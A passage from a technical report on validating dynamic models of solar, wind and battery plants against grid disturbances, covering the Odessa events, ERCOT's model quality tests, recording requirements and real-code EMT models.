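| Misses a brief stop of all inverters | 100 MW for 0.2 seconds | 10% |

All three models would pass a 10 percent error limit. The first model's error may come from a badly matched starting point and be easy to fix. The second model has the best score even though it leaves out a trip. If plants with a combined output of 10,000 megawatts all had the same flaw, a nearby fault could cause a loss of 1,000 megawatts that no study had predicted.

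The length of the comparison window also affects the score. The third model scores 32 percent over a two-second window that includes the whole stop and 6 percent over a full minute. An engineer who picks the window after seeing the curves can therefore make almost any short error look small.

A better test compares particular features of the response. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* proposes comparing the quantity specified in the grid operator's requirement, such as active power two or three seconds after the voltage recovers, and setting the acceptance limit in advance. In the example, the second model would be wrong by 10 megawatts at that moment, and a limit of 5 percent would reject it. The third model would pass, so a check for brief stops needs a separate measure, such as the lowest output during the event.

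### The six plants at Odessa

After the June 2022 disturbance, ERCOT played recordings of the event into the positive-sequence models of six solar plants, which the investigators labeled B, E, P, R, S and T. None of the models showed a notable reduction in output, although the six plants had actually lost 833 megawatts, nearly half of all the solar output lost that day.

ERCOT (2022) lists losses of 259 megawatts at plant P, 176 at R, 104 at S and 12 at T, which leaves 282 for B and E together. Plant S stayed offline until the next day. An error as large as the one at plant P would show up with any choice of score or window.

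Errors in the model of the wider grid cannot explain this result, because the recorded voltage drove each plant model directly. The problem must lie in the plant models, the simulation method or the recordings, and playback alone does not show which. Positive-sequence programs cannot represent most of the trips at Odessa, and a recording with a few dozen voltage values per second smooths out the spikes that caused some of those trips. In any of these cases, a planner who relied on these models would have had no warning.

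ERCOT did not verify any EMT model against the event, although that would have been the natural next step. ESIG's statement that the EMT models could not recreate the plants' behavior either must therefore rest on other evidence. This matters because planners often use EMT models to judge simpler ones. Cheng and Rose doubt that an EMT model deserves its reputation as a "gold standard" unless it emulates the code in the equipment and engineers have thoroughly verified and validated it.

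### What a single event can test

As the example of the 15-degree trip showed, a recorded event tests only the functions it triggers. A model that misses a recorded trip is wrong, but one that closely matches a mild fault may still have errors in the functions that the fault didn't trigger.

The operating conditions also limit the test. A solar plant at 10 percent output has little power to lose, so even a complete trip produces only a small error relative to the plant's rating. At a wind plant, the wind may change during the recording. Pourbeik notes that an aggregate model cannot capture different wind speeds at each turbine, and considers that detail unnecessary for grid studies. An engineer should therefore not tune the model to remove mismatches caused by such wind differences.

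Some mismatches occur because the model is being used for something it wasn't designed to simulate. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resources Power Plant Modeling and Validation Guideline* describes the standard library models as valid for phenomena between roughly 0.1 and 10 hertz and mainly for balanced faults. If a library model fails to match a single-phase fault, the engineer needs a different model for that study, but the parameters are not necessarily wrong.

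Using the same event to tune a model and to prove its accuracy is circular, and tuning can hide the real error, as the previous section explained. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* calls for freezing the model, including its firmware version and protection settings, before the comparison and testing it on an event not used for tuning. That event must be the kind the model is meant to predict. For example, a recording of one dip is not enough if the grid operator requires the site to survive several dips in a row.

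According to the review, inverter-based generators already supply what this protocol requires, which may be true of the best plants. But Castellanos (2025), in *Recent Changes Affecting MOD-026-1*, a Texas RE presentation, cites "widespread evidence of poor model validation" as one reason for NERC's May 2025 alert.

### Why small tests are a poor substitute

Large faults near a plant are rare, so owners usually validate the model with deliberate tests at commissioning. In the approach Pourbeik outlines, the engineer changes the voltage set point by 3 percent and the frequency signal by 0.3 hertz, or typically 0.5 hertz for fast frequency response. The engineer can also change the voltage by switching a capacitor bank.

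These steps test the plant controller well but barely involve the functions that failed in the disturbances. A 3 percent change in voltage is too small to make the inverters take over from the plant controller. For the frequency test, engineers usually feed a false offset into the plant controller, according to ESIG (2025). The inverters still measure the true grid frequency, so the test cannot show whether their own frequency protection would trip.

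Pourbeik's approach covers large disturbances separately. The manufacturer tests a single inverter for ride-through, phase jumps and protection, and validates that inverter's model. Engineers then add the plant's cables and transformers from their nameplate data and check that the model's settings match those in the field. This division is sensible because it is impractical to short-circuit a transmission line every time a plant connects. The approach works only if the installed inverter has the same firmware and settings as the tested one. It also leaves out problems that arise between components, such as a plant controller that slows the inverters' recovery or a feeder relay that trips before they do.

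Even within the normal operating range, the tests are incomplete. ESIG found that crews rarely test whether a solar plant can support voltage at night, and often test wind and solar plants only for their response to high frequency. Tests of how plants behave during large disturbances are uncommon.

A good match in the small tests can also give false confidence. In a presentation for NERC, Quint lists parameters fitted to small-disturbance tests as a sign of a generic model, along with parameters copied from software manuals or other projects. A model tuned to the 3 percent step can reproduce it closely and still contain none of the plant's real fault settings.

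### The recordings engineers need

Many plants store their output only once a minute, so the archive will almost certainly miss a 50-millisecond fault. The archive may show that the output fell, but not whether an inverter tripped, a relay opened or the plant controller held back the recovery.

In NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024), which explains a rule on recorders that a later section covers, NERC notes that an inverter can decide to trip in under 10 milliseconds. The document sets out three kinds of data:

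| Data | Minimum detail | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fault recording | 64 samples per cycle for at least 2 seconds | Waveforms during the fault |
| Continuous disturbance recording | 60 values per second | Recovery and slower swings |
| Event log | Fault codes, alarms and ride-through status from the inverters; breaker positions | Which function acted |

A fault recorder that takes 64 samples per cycle at 60 hertz has 0.26 milliseconds between samples. Some inverters in the 2022 Odessa event tripped after 0.2 milliseconds, so even a fault recorder could miss the spike that tripped them. The inverter's fault code can still show which protection operated, although manufacturers do not use standard codes.

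Investigators need synchronized clocks to put the records in order. NERC asks for plant-level recorder clocks to be accurate to within one millisecond, but allows inverter clocks to be off by 100 milliseconds in either direction. Two inverters' timestamps for the same event could therefore differ by up to 200 milliseconds, four times the length of a typical fault. An investigator may know that one inverter tripped on overvoltage and another on overcurrent without knowing which tripped first.

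Inverters also overwrite their old logs, so the data can disappear before anyone asks for it. NERC wants the data kept available for 20 days. It considers this long enough because investigators usually ask owners to preserve data on the day of a major event or the day after, and then need time to identify the relevant plants.

In the 2022 event, only seven of the 14 affected solar plants gave ERCOT the PMU data it required. Most supplied some high-resolution relay records, but ERCOT's engineers spent a long time finding the ones that had the correct time and included both voltage and current. A year earlier, a NERC working group had supported much more complete recording. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Follow-Up* (2021) repeats the recommendation that at least one inverter on every collector system capture waveforms internally. It describes the necessary functions as standard features of modern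 inverters that owners should enable.

### Checking the model of the whole grid

Playback tests one plant at a time, so it cannot show whether many plants and the grid behave together as predicted. To check that, engineers reconstruct the state of the entire grid just before a disturbance, simulate the sequence of events, and compare the result with recordings from many places. Kosterev and colleagues used four criteria for the comparison: the frequency and damping of the swings; the change in the direct-current line's behavior; the average course of voltage, power and frequency; and the timing of the swings in different parts of the grid.

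*Causal Discovery for Resiliency-Prioritized Transmission Expansion Planning in Power Systems* (2026) applies similar criteria to a grid with many inverters, accepting a model only after three checks against PMU data. The natural swings must have the right frequency and damping, the right regions must swing against each other, and the simulated voltage and frequency must follow the recorded events. The data must come from periods when the same breakers were open and closed, because a different network has different natural swings.

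If the model fails the check, the method adjusts uncertain parameters, such as PLL gains and droop, within the manufacturers' ranges. These ranges exclude absurd values, but many combinations of plant settings could still produce the same few swings. Because the method uses a linear model, which cannot represent a severe fault exactly, it replaces the fault with an artificial disturbance fitted to past fault recordings. It therefore does not test how an individual inverter responds to the fault itself.

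Errors at different plants can cancel in a whole-grid comparison. If a simulation overstates the loss at one plant by 100 megawatts and understates it at another by the same amount, the simulated frequency may still match the recording almost perfectly. The result also depends on which events the engineer enters by hand. In the 1996 study, the generator trips at McNary were part of the sequence to reproduce. An engineer who also entered the recorded solar losses at Odessa by hand could match the frequency without learning whether the plant models predict those losses.

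Whole-grid validation is therefore most useful alongside playback. After the first Odessa event, NERC recommended that ERCOT validate its entire system with EMT models, which would include the fast protections and the plants' effect on one another. Its working group endorsed the recommendation and cited it as an example of why planners need to collect such models.

### Automated validation and parameter estimation

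Playback takes a lot of manual work, so an operator with hundreds of plants cannot easily repeat it after every fault. *Inverter Model Validation and Calibration Using Phasor Measurement Unit data* (2024) reported that automated tools for inverter plants were scarce and attributed this to the lack of standard procedures and manufacturers' reluctance to share their models.

*Verify & Validate + Calibrate Tool (V²Cal) for Automated Model Parameters Tuning* (Etingov and Biswas, 2026) describes software from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that automatically finds the disturbance in PMU or fault-recorder data, matches the starting conditions, runs the playback and produces a report. Its error measure includes the rate of change, the overshoot and the final value as well as the mismatch at each sample, which should make a lasting partial trip harder to miss than with a plain average.

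The software then ranks the parameters by their influence on the plant's active or reactive power, and the user chooses which ones to tune. Each trial requires a full simulation, so the software builds a statistical approximation of the error and uses it to pick the next values to try. It alternates between tuning the settings that link active power to frequency and those that link reactive power to voltage, until neither group yields a significant improvement.

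The tool works with a positive-sequence program, and support for EMT software is still in development. Etingov and Biswas recommend checking positive-sequence models against EMT models for severe events. Automation makes it practical to find more plants whose models are wrong, but tuning cannot add a trip that the model lacks.

Other researchers estimate parameters continuously. *Observability and parameter estimation of a generic model* (2025) uses Kalman filters, which predict the next measurement, compare it with the actual one and correct the parameters. The model represents many small inverters on a distribution network as one. In a test with a series of voltage steps, the model's response with a parameter set from NERC deviated noticeably from the reference, especially while the voltage was changing, and the estimated parameters reduced this error. The reference was itself a simulated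 system sampled 30 times a second, so the test does not show how well the filters would work on field recordings. The method also depends on how strongly the disturbance excites the model, because the filter cannot correct a parameter that has no effect on the recorded output.

*Transmission Data-Driven User-Defined Model for Inverter-based and Conventional Power Plants* (Mahapatra, Munikoti and Follum, 2024) instead uses machine learning to predict a plant's combined response from measurements taken where it connects to the grid. This method could help a planner who cannot get the manufacturer's equations. But like a tuned model, the learned model has no basis for predicting a trip if the recorded events contain none.

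## What do model quality tests before connection prove?

Playback requires a recording of the plant during a disturbance, so it can't be done before the plant connects. Grid operators therefore begin by testing the submitted model in simulation. In their report on the first Odessa event, NERC and Texas RE called ERCOT one of North America's leading organizations in setting requirements for these tests, but found that the tests had not revealed the tripping seen in the field.

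### ERCOT's tests and pass criteria

ERCOT's *DWG Procedure Manual Revision 25* (2026) contains the current version of the tests. The plant's owner connects the model of the whole plant to an ideal voltage source, which replaces the Texas grid, and then changes the source's voltage, frequency or angle. The owner submits the plots and simulation files.

| Test | Simulated disturbance | Expected response |
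|---|---|---|
| Flat start | None, for at least 20 seconds | Voltage, frequency and power stay almost constant |
| Voltage step | 3% up; 3% down | Reactive power moves to or near its limit to correct the voltage; active power holds |
| Frequency step | 0.3 Hz up; 0.3 Hz down | Active power follows the droop and deadband settings |
| Low-voltage ride-through | A fall to zero with gradual recovery; a series of separate dips | No momentary cessation; reactive support; full active power within one second of voltage recovery |
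| High-voltage ride-through | High voltage that settles at 1.1 pu | The plant absorbs reactive power, ideally within 0.5 seconds; active power holds |
| Weak grid | Four-cycle faults, each followed by a weaker connection | Stable operation down to a short-circuit ratio of 3 |
| Phase-angle jump (EMT only) | Sudden jumps in both directions | No fixed limit; the test finds the largest jump the model survives |

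The frequency test begins with the plant at 80 percent of its maximum output. With the droop and deadband from the earlier example, a 100-megawatt plant with power to spare should increase its output from 80 to about 89 megawatts. Owners of wind and solar plants repeat the test with no power to spare. The model fails this second test if it still raises its output, because the available wind or sunlight could not supply the extra power.

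The short-circuit ratio compares the grid's strength at the connection with the plant's size. For a 200-megawatt wind farm, a ratio of 3 means that the grid can deliver 600 megavolt-amperes into a short circuit there. The owner sets the ratio by adding a line with a reactance of

X = 100 / (SCR × P)

where P is the plant's capacity in megawatts and X is in per unit on a 100-megavolt-ampere base. The reactance in this example rises from 0.1 at a ratio of 5 to 0.42 at 1.2. A model that trips at 3 is unacceptable. If it trips at 1.5, the owner has to give a technical reason.

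ERCOT suggests starting the phase-angle test with a jump of 180 degrees and reducing it by 30 degrees at a time until the model rides through. A model that includes the 15-degree protection found at Odessa would trip at every step down to 30 degrees. A model of the same plant without that protection might ride through a much larger jump and would appear to perform better. ERCOT does set a criterion for batteries that offer advanced grid support. When the angle jumps by 10 degrees, their active power must briefly change by at least 20 percent of the plant's rating to oppose the jump, unless the inverter reaches its current limit.

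The owner also plots the results from different programs on the same axes. ERCOT uses PSS/E for planning and TSAT for operations, both positive-sequence programs, and PSCAD for EMT studies. The responses have to agree as far as each program's capability allows, but ERCOT sets no numerical tolerance and relies on engineering judgment. Agreement is useful because planners can move between programs without getting contradictory results. But it is weak evidence of accuracy, because the models may all omit the same protection. If only the EMT model contains a fast trip, its curve will differ from the others, and an owner could make them agree by removing the trip.

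None of the listed tests applies an unbalanced fault, so even a perfect model could pass them all without showing the dc voltage ripple that tripped inverters at three plants in 2022.

### What PGRR-085 added

ERCOT introduced the quality tests in May 2020 through a change to its planning guide. A second change, PGRR-085, took effect on March 1, 2021. Rose (2021), in *Review of Dynamic Model Requirements*, separates its two main additions:

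- **Hardware benchmark.** The manufacturer or owner applies the same disturbances to a real inverter and to its EMT model, and compares the responses. The tests cover voltage steps, ride-through, weak grids and phase jumps. They also include a scan of how the inverter responds to small oscillations between 5 and 55 hertz.
- **Parameter verification.** The owner submits evidence, such as screenshots or signed commissioning reports, that the model's adjustable settings match those in the field.

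The first addition directly tests accuracy, which the quality tests do not. It would probably have exposed the missing phase-jump protection, because the manufacturer had left that function enabled at most of its plants. But the benchmark uses an inverter with typical default settings, and one report can serve every project with that type of inverter. The benchmark also leaves out the plant controller, transformers and feeder relays, and ERCOT sets no numerical limit on how far the model may differ from the hardware.

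The quality tests and the hardware benchmark apply only when an owner submits a new or updated model, so an existing plant can keep an untested model if its owner submits nothing. NERC and Texas RE found that most generators installed before May 2020 had never gone through the quality tests. ERCOT's *Dynamics Working Group Procedure Manual* (2025) requires an EMT model for plants installed before 2015 only if ERCOT requests one.

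PGRR-085's parameter verification requirement also applies to existing plants, although NERC and Texas RE describe the rule as not retroactive. Under the rule text in ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2021), owners of existing plants had to submit a first verification report between March 2022 and March 2023, and must submit another at least every ten years. Any owner who changes a setting has to submit a report within 30 days.

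### Plant M

One solar plant in the Odessa events shows that a model can pass quality tests while the plant performs badly. ERCOT's *Odessa 2 Update* (2022) reports that this plant, Plant M, lost 147 megawatts in both 2021 and 2022. It was apparently the plant where all the feeder relays tripped on overvoltage in 2021, since no other plant on ERCOT's list lost that amount.

The second loss had a different cause. ERCOT's *Odessa Disturbance 2* (2022) describes inverters that used all their current for reactive power during the voltage dip and then took about ten seconds to recover. ERCOT had identified the problem after the 2021 event, but the owner was still adjusting the settings in July 2022. In its final review, NERC put the loss at 146 megawatts and attributed it to a disabled ride-through mode, although the plant's model had passed ERCOT's quality check. The two accounts may refer to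 the same setting, because the owner planned to fix the problem by changing the ride-through mode so that the inverters would keep supplying active power.

A model that took ten seconds to recover would fail ERCOT's current one-second limit. If the same limit applied when Plant M's model passed, the simulated plant must have recovered much faster than the real one. The test result would then have been correct for the model but would not have shown how the equipment would behave.

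Parameter verification could have caught a disabled mode if the owner checked that setting. But if Plant M was already in commercial operation when PGRR-085 took effect, its first report could have been due as late as nine months after the second disturbance. A playback of the 2021 event would have been another chance to find the discrepancy.

### Do the tests reward the wrong model?

NERC has criticized tests of acceptable performance for encouraging owners to submit a model that passes rather than one that is accurate. An owner seeking permission to connect has to explain the failure or change the plant if an accurate model trips in the ride-through test, but has to do neither if an inaccurate model stays connected.

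ERCOT's experience with plant controllers supports this. *Accurate Dynamic Models and Submission Requirements in the Interconnection Process* (Rezvani, 2025) reports that developers submitted models with very high reactive gains and no communication delay, although every real controller has some delay. Some developers chose the controller's manufacturer only after the last stability study, and gave ERCOT a realistic model during commissioning. *Declaring Power Plant Controllers in QSA* (Rose and Zuloaga, 2025) adds that some of the installed controllers appear unable to meet the test criteria.

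The tests favor models that assume an ideal controller, but this does not prove that developers deliberately cheat. A developer who has not yet bought a controller has to assume something about it, and an ideal controller is an easy assumption. Even a developer who wants an accurate model may not be able to get one. ESIG's *Interconnection Office Hours FAQ* (2026) explains that many controller manufacturers cannot yet consistently supply models and test evidence of the required quality.

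ESIG's *EMT Model Testing Intake* (2025) describes ERCOT's tests as emphasizing accuracy, with some performance requirements specific to ERCOT. That is a fair description of the whole program since PGRR-085, which includes the hardware benchmark. It fits the quality tests less well, because nearly all their criteria describe how a good plant should behave. Their stated purpose in the rule is to ensure the quality of models and their consistency across software.

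A better reason for the tests is that they catch unusable models early and set a minimum standard. Basic errors are common enough to make this worthwhile. CAISO's *Dynamic Model Review Guideline for Inverter Based Interconnection Requests* warns that the program PSLF reads parameters by their position in the file and ignores their names. If an owner lists them in the wrong order, every number may look correct next to its name while the program assigns it to a different function. A simulated voltage step could reveal this error in seconds.

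Rose (2026), in *MOD-026-2 and ERCOT model review process*, lists the five main reasons why ERCOT rejects models:

1. The owner left out the newer ride-through tests.
2. The model groups the plant's units differently from the plant's registration.
3. Files for one of the two current PSS/E versions are missing.
4. The required template is missing.
5. The responses in PSS/E, TSAT and PSCAD do not match.

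The first four concern missing or inconsistent submissions, and the fifth compares one model with another. None compares a model with the plant. The list may partly reflect what reviewers can easily detect, so it cannot show that mismatches with the equipment are rarer.

The tests can also expose problems in a plant if its model is accurate. Rezvani describes technicians who changed reactive power limits in the field, after which the facility failed the quality tests, in some cases by tripping during ride-through. Others retuned controls to pass the commissioning tests for voltage and frequency control, which worsened the response to large disturbances. The commissioning tests alone would not have revealed these side effects to ERCOT. It found them only because the owners updated their models, and an owner who expects a rejection has a reason not to submit an update.

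ERCOT has tried to reduce the incentive by asking developers to declare the controller's manufacturer and model number early. A later change may require a new study, so an unrealistic assumption can delay the developer. Under another rule, PGRR-109, owners of existing plants must request a review before they change settings that affect the plant's response. ERCOT's *Review of PGRR 109 Model Review Process* (2025) calls for plots that show the test results from before and after the change together.

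These additions address much of NERC's criticism for a new plant's inverters. Parameter verification finds wrong settings, and the hardware benchmark can find missing functions. They do much less for the rest of the plant. The benchmark excludes the plant controller, even though ERCOT identifies it as a leading cause of differences between the plant as studied and the plant as installed. Verification covers only the settings that engineers commonly adjust, so it would miss a hard-coded trip threshold or a relay that the model omits.

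A planner therefore learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. A failure means something is wrong with the model or the plant. A pass rules out some basic errors, but the model may still have wrong settings or lack a trip function. ERCOT is preparing its own quality tests for data centers and other large computing loads. *ERCOT Large Load Modeling Requirements and Model Quality Test* (Kang, 2026) warns that completing these tests is not a finding that the load will comply with the rules in operation. The same reasoning applies to generators.

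Like playback, the tests examine one plant at a time. *Forum for the Implementation of Reliability Standards for Transmission (i2X FIRST)* (2025), a set of slides from a US Department of Energy forum, warns that such tests do not guarantee reliable behavior on a stressed grid. Planners also have to simulate faults and line outages in a model of the surrounding grid.

### How other operators screen models

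Outside Texas, FERC Order 2023 sets some common modeling requirements, but operators still use different tests and disagree about which models to accept.

MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has moved toward ERCOT's approach. DOE's *i2x September Meeting Presentations* (2025) lists four required models for each plant: a standard library model and a user-defined model in PSS/E, a user-defined model in TSAT, and a PSCAD model. MISO bases its tests on IEEE 2800, a voluntary standard for how inverter plants should perform. Under MISO's 2025 proposal, the developer would write a report on model quality and performance, which MISO and the transmission owner would review. According to the software company gridmo, version 32 of MISO's interconnection manual, which has an appendix on models of inverter plants, dates from December 2025.

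ATC, a transmission company in MISO's region, also asks that the PSCAD file show the inverter's manufacturer and exact version, along with up-to-date settings for all equipment (ATC, 2024). This makes it harder to submit a model of a different product, but a reviewer who sees only the file cannot tell whether the settings match those used in the field.

New York's grid operator, NYISO, covers existing plants more fully than ERCOT does. It requires EMT models of all inverter plants, whether planned, under construction or operating, according to ESIG's *September 23 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025). The models must represent the equipment as planned and as installed, and the EMT and positive-sequence versions must agree. NYISO prefers standard library models but accepts others.

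The Maine utility CMP requires PSS/E standard library models for inverter-based plants on its distribution network, citing a procedure of ISO New England, the regional grid operator. These models are easier to maintain and compare, but under this rule a developer cannot use the manufacturer's own positive-sequence model to represent a function that the library lacks.

PJM, which operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region and parts of the Midwest, also tests EMT models. Its guideline, PJM (2026), has a section on quality test cases in PSCAD.

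None of these operators appears to have published pass and failure rates. ERCOT lists reasons for rejecting models but gives no counts. A high pass rate would be hard to interpret because developers can correct a model before they submit it. It would be more useful to know how many of the models that passed were later unable to reproduce a real disturbance.

### Automating the tests

Running every test in several programs takes a lot of work, and the number of tests is growing. ESIG says one 2025 set for EMT models has about 50 tests. ERCOT's engineers have therefore written software to run the tests. Wang's *ERCOT PSCAD Study Experiences* describes PCAR, which runs PSCAD quality tests in parallel and plots the results alongside those from PSS/E. DMView and PMView, the free tools that Cheng and Rose use for playback, can also run quality tests.

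MISO also made automation a focus of its new requirements, and gridmo sells software with a template for them. The Department of Energy's i2X STITCH program is working to standardize and automate interconnection studies across operators, and scheduled a June 2026 meeting on the ERCOT and MISO processes.

Automation lets reviewers repeat the full set of tests whenever a model changes, which should make it easier to spot updates that alter the plant's response. The tests still measure the same things, however, and developers can use the same tools to adjust a model until it passes.

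The software also needs working model files. ERCOT set a deadline of June 1, 2026 for models compatible with a new version of PSS/E. By its review that month, six manufacturers had supplied complete files and GE had supplied some. The files from Vestas and Sungrow were still missing, so owners of plants with their equipment could not submit a complete model.

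## Does running the manufacturer's own control code solve the problem?

Running the manufacturer's own control code solves only part of the problem. A real-code model runs the same control program in the simulation as the inverter runs in the field, so nobody has to rewrite the controls for the simulator. This can remove structural errors and fill in missing functions, but the program still needs the right settings, and someone still has to model the hardware around it.

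### How a real-code model works

Many manufacturers write their control software in the programming language C. To make a real-code model, they add a small amount of interface code, called a wrapper, and compile everything into a dynamic link library (DLL), a file of machine code that another program can load and run. The simulator takes the place of the inverter's hardware. It calculates the voltages and currents and passes them to the library, which returns any trip signals and the commands for the switches.

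A real controller reads its sensors at fixed intervals, so the simulator has to call the library at the same intervals. If the controller runs every 100 microseconds and the simulator advances in 20-microsecond steps, the simulator calls the library at every fifth step and holds the library's outputs constant in between.

The controller also needs values from earlier calls, such as the PLL's angle or the time since the voltage fell below a threshold. If the library kept these state variables in its own memory, two plants sharing it could overwrite each other's timers. The simulator should therefore store a separate set for each plant, which also lets an engineer save a simulation midway and restart it from there.

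A "real code" model does not necessarily contain all of the equipment's software. NERC notes in its 2023 guideline on EMT models that the amount included varies by manufacturer, although the inverter and plant controls are often included.

### The IEEE/CIGRE interface

Manufacturers' libraries have usually worked with only one simulation program. To change this, a joint working group of IEEE and CIGRE, two international engineering associations, designed a common interface. CIGRE's *Guidelines for use of real-code in EMT models* puts the group's membership at more than 100, including manufacturers, software developers and users. A simulation with the interface runs in these stages:

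| Stage | What the simulator and library do |
|---|---|
| Loading | The simulator reads the model's version, sampling interval, inputs, outputs and parameters, with their units and default values |
| Parameter check | The library checks the values the user has entered |
| Initialization | The library calculates its state variables from the plant's starting conditions |
| Each sampling instant | The simulator passes in measurements, parameters, the time and the stored state; the library returns its outputs and the new state |
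| End | The simulator closes the library and frees the memory |

The description that the simulator reads at the start saves manual work. The EMT program EMTP, for example, uses it to create the model's connections automatically (Stepanov, 2023, *CIGRE IEEE DLL*).

The interface covers only control and protection, so an engineer still has to build the switches, filters, transformers and dc side in each simulation program. The same library can run in a positive-sequence program, but it would receive only that program's simplified voltage. The code would include the overvoltage protection that tripped inverters within 0.2 milliseconds at Odessa, but the simplified voltage would not include the spike that triggered it.

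In principle, a library built this way keeps working when a software company updates its simulator. But the interface is not yet a formal standard, and *EMT modelling and simulation of grid following converters in Modelica* (2026) reports that only a few commercial EMT programs have adopted it.

### What real code gets right

An engineer who rebuilds a controller from diagrams can easily introduce small differences. For this reason, NERC advises against building fast inverter controls, such as the PLL, from the simulator's standard blocks. At Odessa, some inverters would probably trip on a phase shift of 10 degrees, so a slightly different filter in the model could change whether the simulated inverter stays connected.

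Real code can also include logic that nobody documented. If the manufacturer had compiled its complete protection code into the model of the inverters with the 15-degree phase-jump protection, the model would have included that function even if no planner had asked for it.

The manufacturer's own code can still run with wrong parameters, such as a threshold that differs from the one on site. Speakers at a 2025 US Department of Energy forum considered this the bigger problem, according to DOE's *IBR Plant Modeling Requirements and Best Practices* (2025). They thought engineers could already validate models of individual inverters well, for example with real code, but argued that validation is meaningless if the model doesn't match the settings and protections on site.

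### What a planner cannot inspect

Manufacturers compete on their control algorithms, which anyone with the source code could copy, so they deliver the code as compiled libraries. DOE reports that they hesitate to share proprietary details even with the developers and consultants who build the plant models. A planner can change the inputs and visible parameters and observe the outputs, but cannot read the control logic.

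This makes it hard to tell which protections the model contains. Some may be disabled by default, and a reviewer can easily overlook them. If a simulated plant stays connected after a 20-degree phase jump, its phase-jump protection may be absent, switched off or set to a higher threshold, and the simulation would look the same in each case. If the protection is absent, the manufacturer has to supply a new library. Otherwise, changing a parameter may be enough, if the user can change it.

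The planner also depends on the manufacturer to identify the firmware, because any version number in the library is one the manufacturer wrote into the wrapper. NERC recommends a document that maps each firmware version to a model version. Even a correct map becomes outdated if a technician updates the inverters and nobody requests a new library.

Matching the model's parameters to the settings on site can be difficult. A consultant from Elevate Energy Consulting told the DOE forum about a plant whose settings, model and documentation used inconsistent names for the same things. Some manufacturers supply files that translate between the names, but each uses its own format. Elevate has proposed a common format, the ".IBR" file, so that comparing the model with the site settings would take about five minutes.

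### NERC's draft uniform model

A NERC working group is addressing a related problem with a white paper on a uniform user interface and internal structure for EMT models of inverter plants. According to ERCOT, the draft also defines a framework for automated testing. NERC's inverter subcommittee discussed the draft on April 16, 2026 (Henry 2026, *April 2026 NERC Update*), and a revised version was on the agenda for August 20 (Henry 2026, *August 2026 NERC Update*).

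*EMT Modeling Guidelines, Applicable Standards and Resources* (Thant, 2026) lists a uniform plant model separately from NERC's work on moving models between simulation programs. The IEEE/CIGRE interface connects a controller's code to a simulator, whereas a uniform plant model would also organize the rest of the plant model around the controller. A reviewer could then look for the same relay or transformer in the same place in every model, and run the same tests without writing new scripts for each manufacturer.

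Neither would let users inspect the compiled code. A white paper is also only advisory, and NERC's separate project for a mandatory EMT modeling standard was on hold in August 2026. The draft standard failed its first ballot in late 2025, which drew 78 sets of comments from about 111 companies.

### Hardware, time steps and computing time

Some protections are built in hardware, so the manufacturer's control code does not include them. For example, an inverter may have a circuit that blocks the switches directly when the current is too high, and the modeler has to represent it separately. NERC therefore asks for models that cover both software and hardware protections. It also rejects the use of an ideal dc voltage source if the source prevents a protection from operating. With such a source, even a model running the manufacturer's own firmware could not reproduce the dc imbalance trips of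 2022.

Errors can also arise where the code meets the simulator. A digital controller typically adds up an error signal at every call:

s(new) = s(old) + K × e × T

Here s is the running sum, e the error, K a gain and T the controller's sampling interval. The code contains a fixed value of T, such as 100 microseconds. Even if the code is correct, a simulator that mistakenly calls it every 50 microseconds will make the sum grow twice as fast as in the real inverter. A protection function that waits for ten consecutive readings would trip after 0.5 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond.

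The IEEE/CIGRE interface reduces this risk because the library includes its own sampling interval. Small timing errors can remain if the simulator's step does not divide evenly into that interval. With steps of 30 microseconds, a controller due every 100 microseconds would run at 120, 210 and 300 microseconds, at intervals of 120, 90 and 90. These errors may not matter for voltage control, but they could for a protection function with a 0.2-millisecond delay.

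The slow speed of EMT simulation is another limit. Debnath and Mishra (2026), in *EMT Webinar Series*, list it among the current challenges, along with the difficulty of moving simulations between programs. One demanding model can slow a whole study. If it needs 10-microsecond steps and the other plants' models can use 50-microsecond steps, a simulation with a single common step takes five times as many steps as it would without that model. NERC's checklist calls for models that work over a range of time steps, with documentation of the largest step at which they remain accurate.

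### Comparisons with real equipment

There appears to be little public evidence on how closely real-code models match installed plants. Attendees at the DOE forum heard about one comparison with a field event, in which a plant had responded somewhat abnormally to a disturbance. Engineers tried to reproduce the response with an EMT model that everyone had assumed was verified. The model had passed the grid operator's tests and performed very well in simulated disturbances, but the equipment needed further investigation.

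DOE gives no error figures and does not say whether this model contained real code. The case shows that a trusted EMT model can be wrong, but it does not specifically test real code. The forum's summary recommends hardware-in-the-loop tests even for real-code models. NERC similarly warns that real code is not validated until someone confirms that it matches the installed equipment.

In 2026, NERC was still working out how to score such comparisons. A draft white paper on validating equipment models was open for public comment from August 4 to September 3, according to Henry. ERCOT says one measure under discussion is the maximum absolute error, the largest gap between the measured and simulated curves at any moment.

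The maximum error would show some errors that an average hides. In the earlier example of a 100-megawatt plant whose model misses a brief stop of all inverters, the average error was 10 percent, but the maximum would be 100 percent. However, a good model could score badly if its curve drops a few milliseconds too early, so the recordings have to be carefully aligned before the comparison.

### The cost of upkeep

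A compiled library has to stay compatible with the simulator as well as the plant. ERCOT's move to version 36 of PSS/E, its planning program, is an example. The libraries used in PSS/E contain positive-sequence models and not necessarily the inverter's real code, but owners depend on the manufacturer in the same way.

ERCOT's *Requirement to submit dynamic models compatible with PSS/E version 36* (2025) gave owners 13 months' notice, from May 2, 2025 to June 1, 2026. Owners of plants with standard library models generally did not need to do anything. Owners of plants with user-defined models had to submit new files with new quality tests, which they could do only after the manufacturer had released a compatible library.

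On June 18, *PSS/E v36 Transition OEM DLL Status & Path Forward* (Danielson, 2026) listed seven of the nine manufacturers as finished, including Sungrow, one of those that had missed the deadline. Vestas and GE still had work to do.

ERCOT still had models during the delay, because owners had to keep supplying version 35 files until the transition was complete. The next change may be easier, because version 36 can produce libraries that are meant to work with all later versions of PSS/E. But more owners will soon need version 36 files, because ERAG, the group that coordinates grid models for the eastern United States and Canada, has announced version 36 for its 2027 series of models (ERAG, 2026).

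The Australian Energy Market Operator handled the same transition differently. It requires the source code of PSS/E models, so it could convert the models of operating plants itself. Its *PSS®E 36 Transition* (2025) told the plants' owners that they did not need to act. For new projects, it asked for simulations in both the old and new versions, including voltage and frequency changes large enough to trigger protections. A manufacturer could have a model version approved once and then run only a shorter set of tests at each site.

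Support becomes less certain as equipment ages. ESIG's *EMT Model Creation and Benchmarking* (2025) says that models made years later for older equipment are often "best guesses", and that they are expensive because each is a one-off job for specialists. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody may be able to recompile the library or explain what it contains.

### Open models, contracts and attestations

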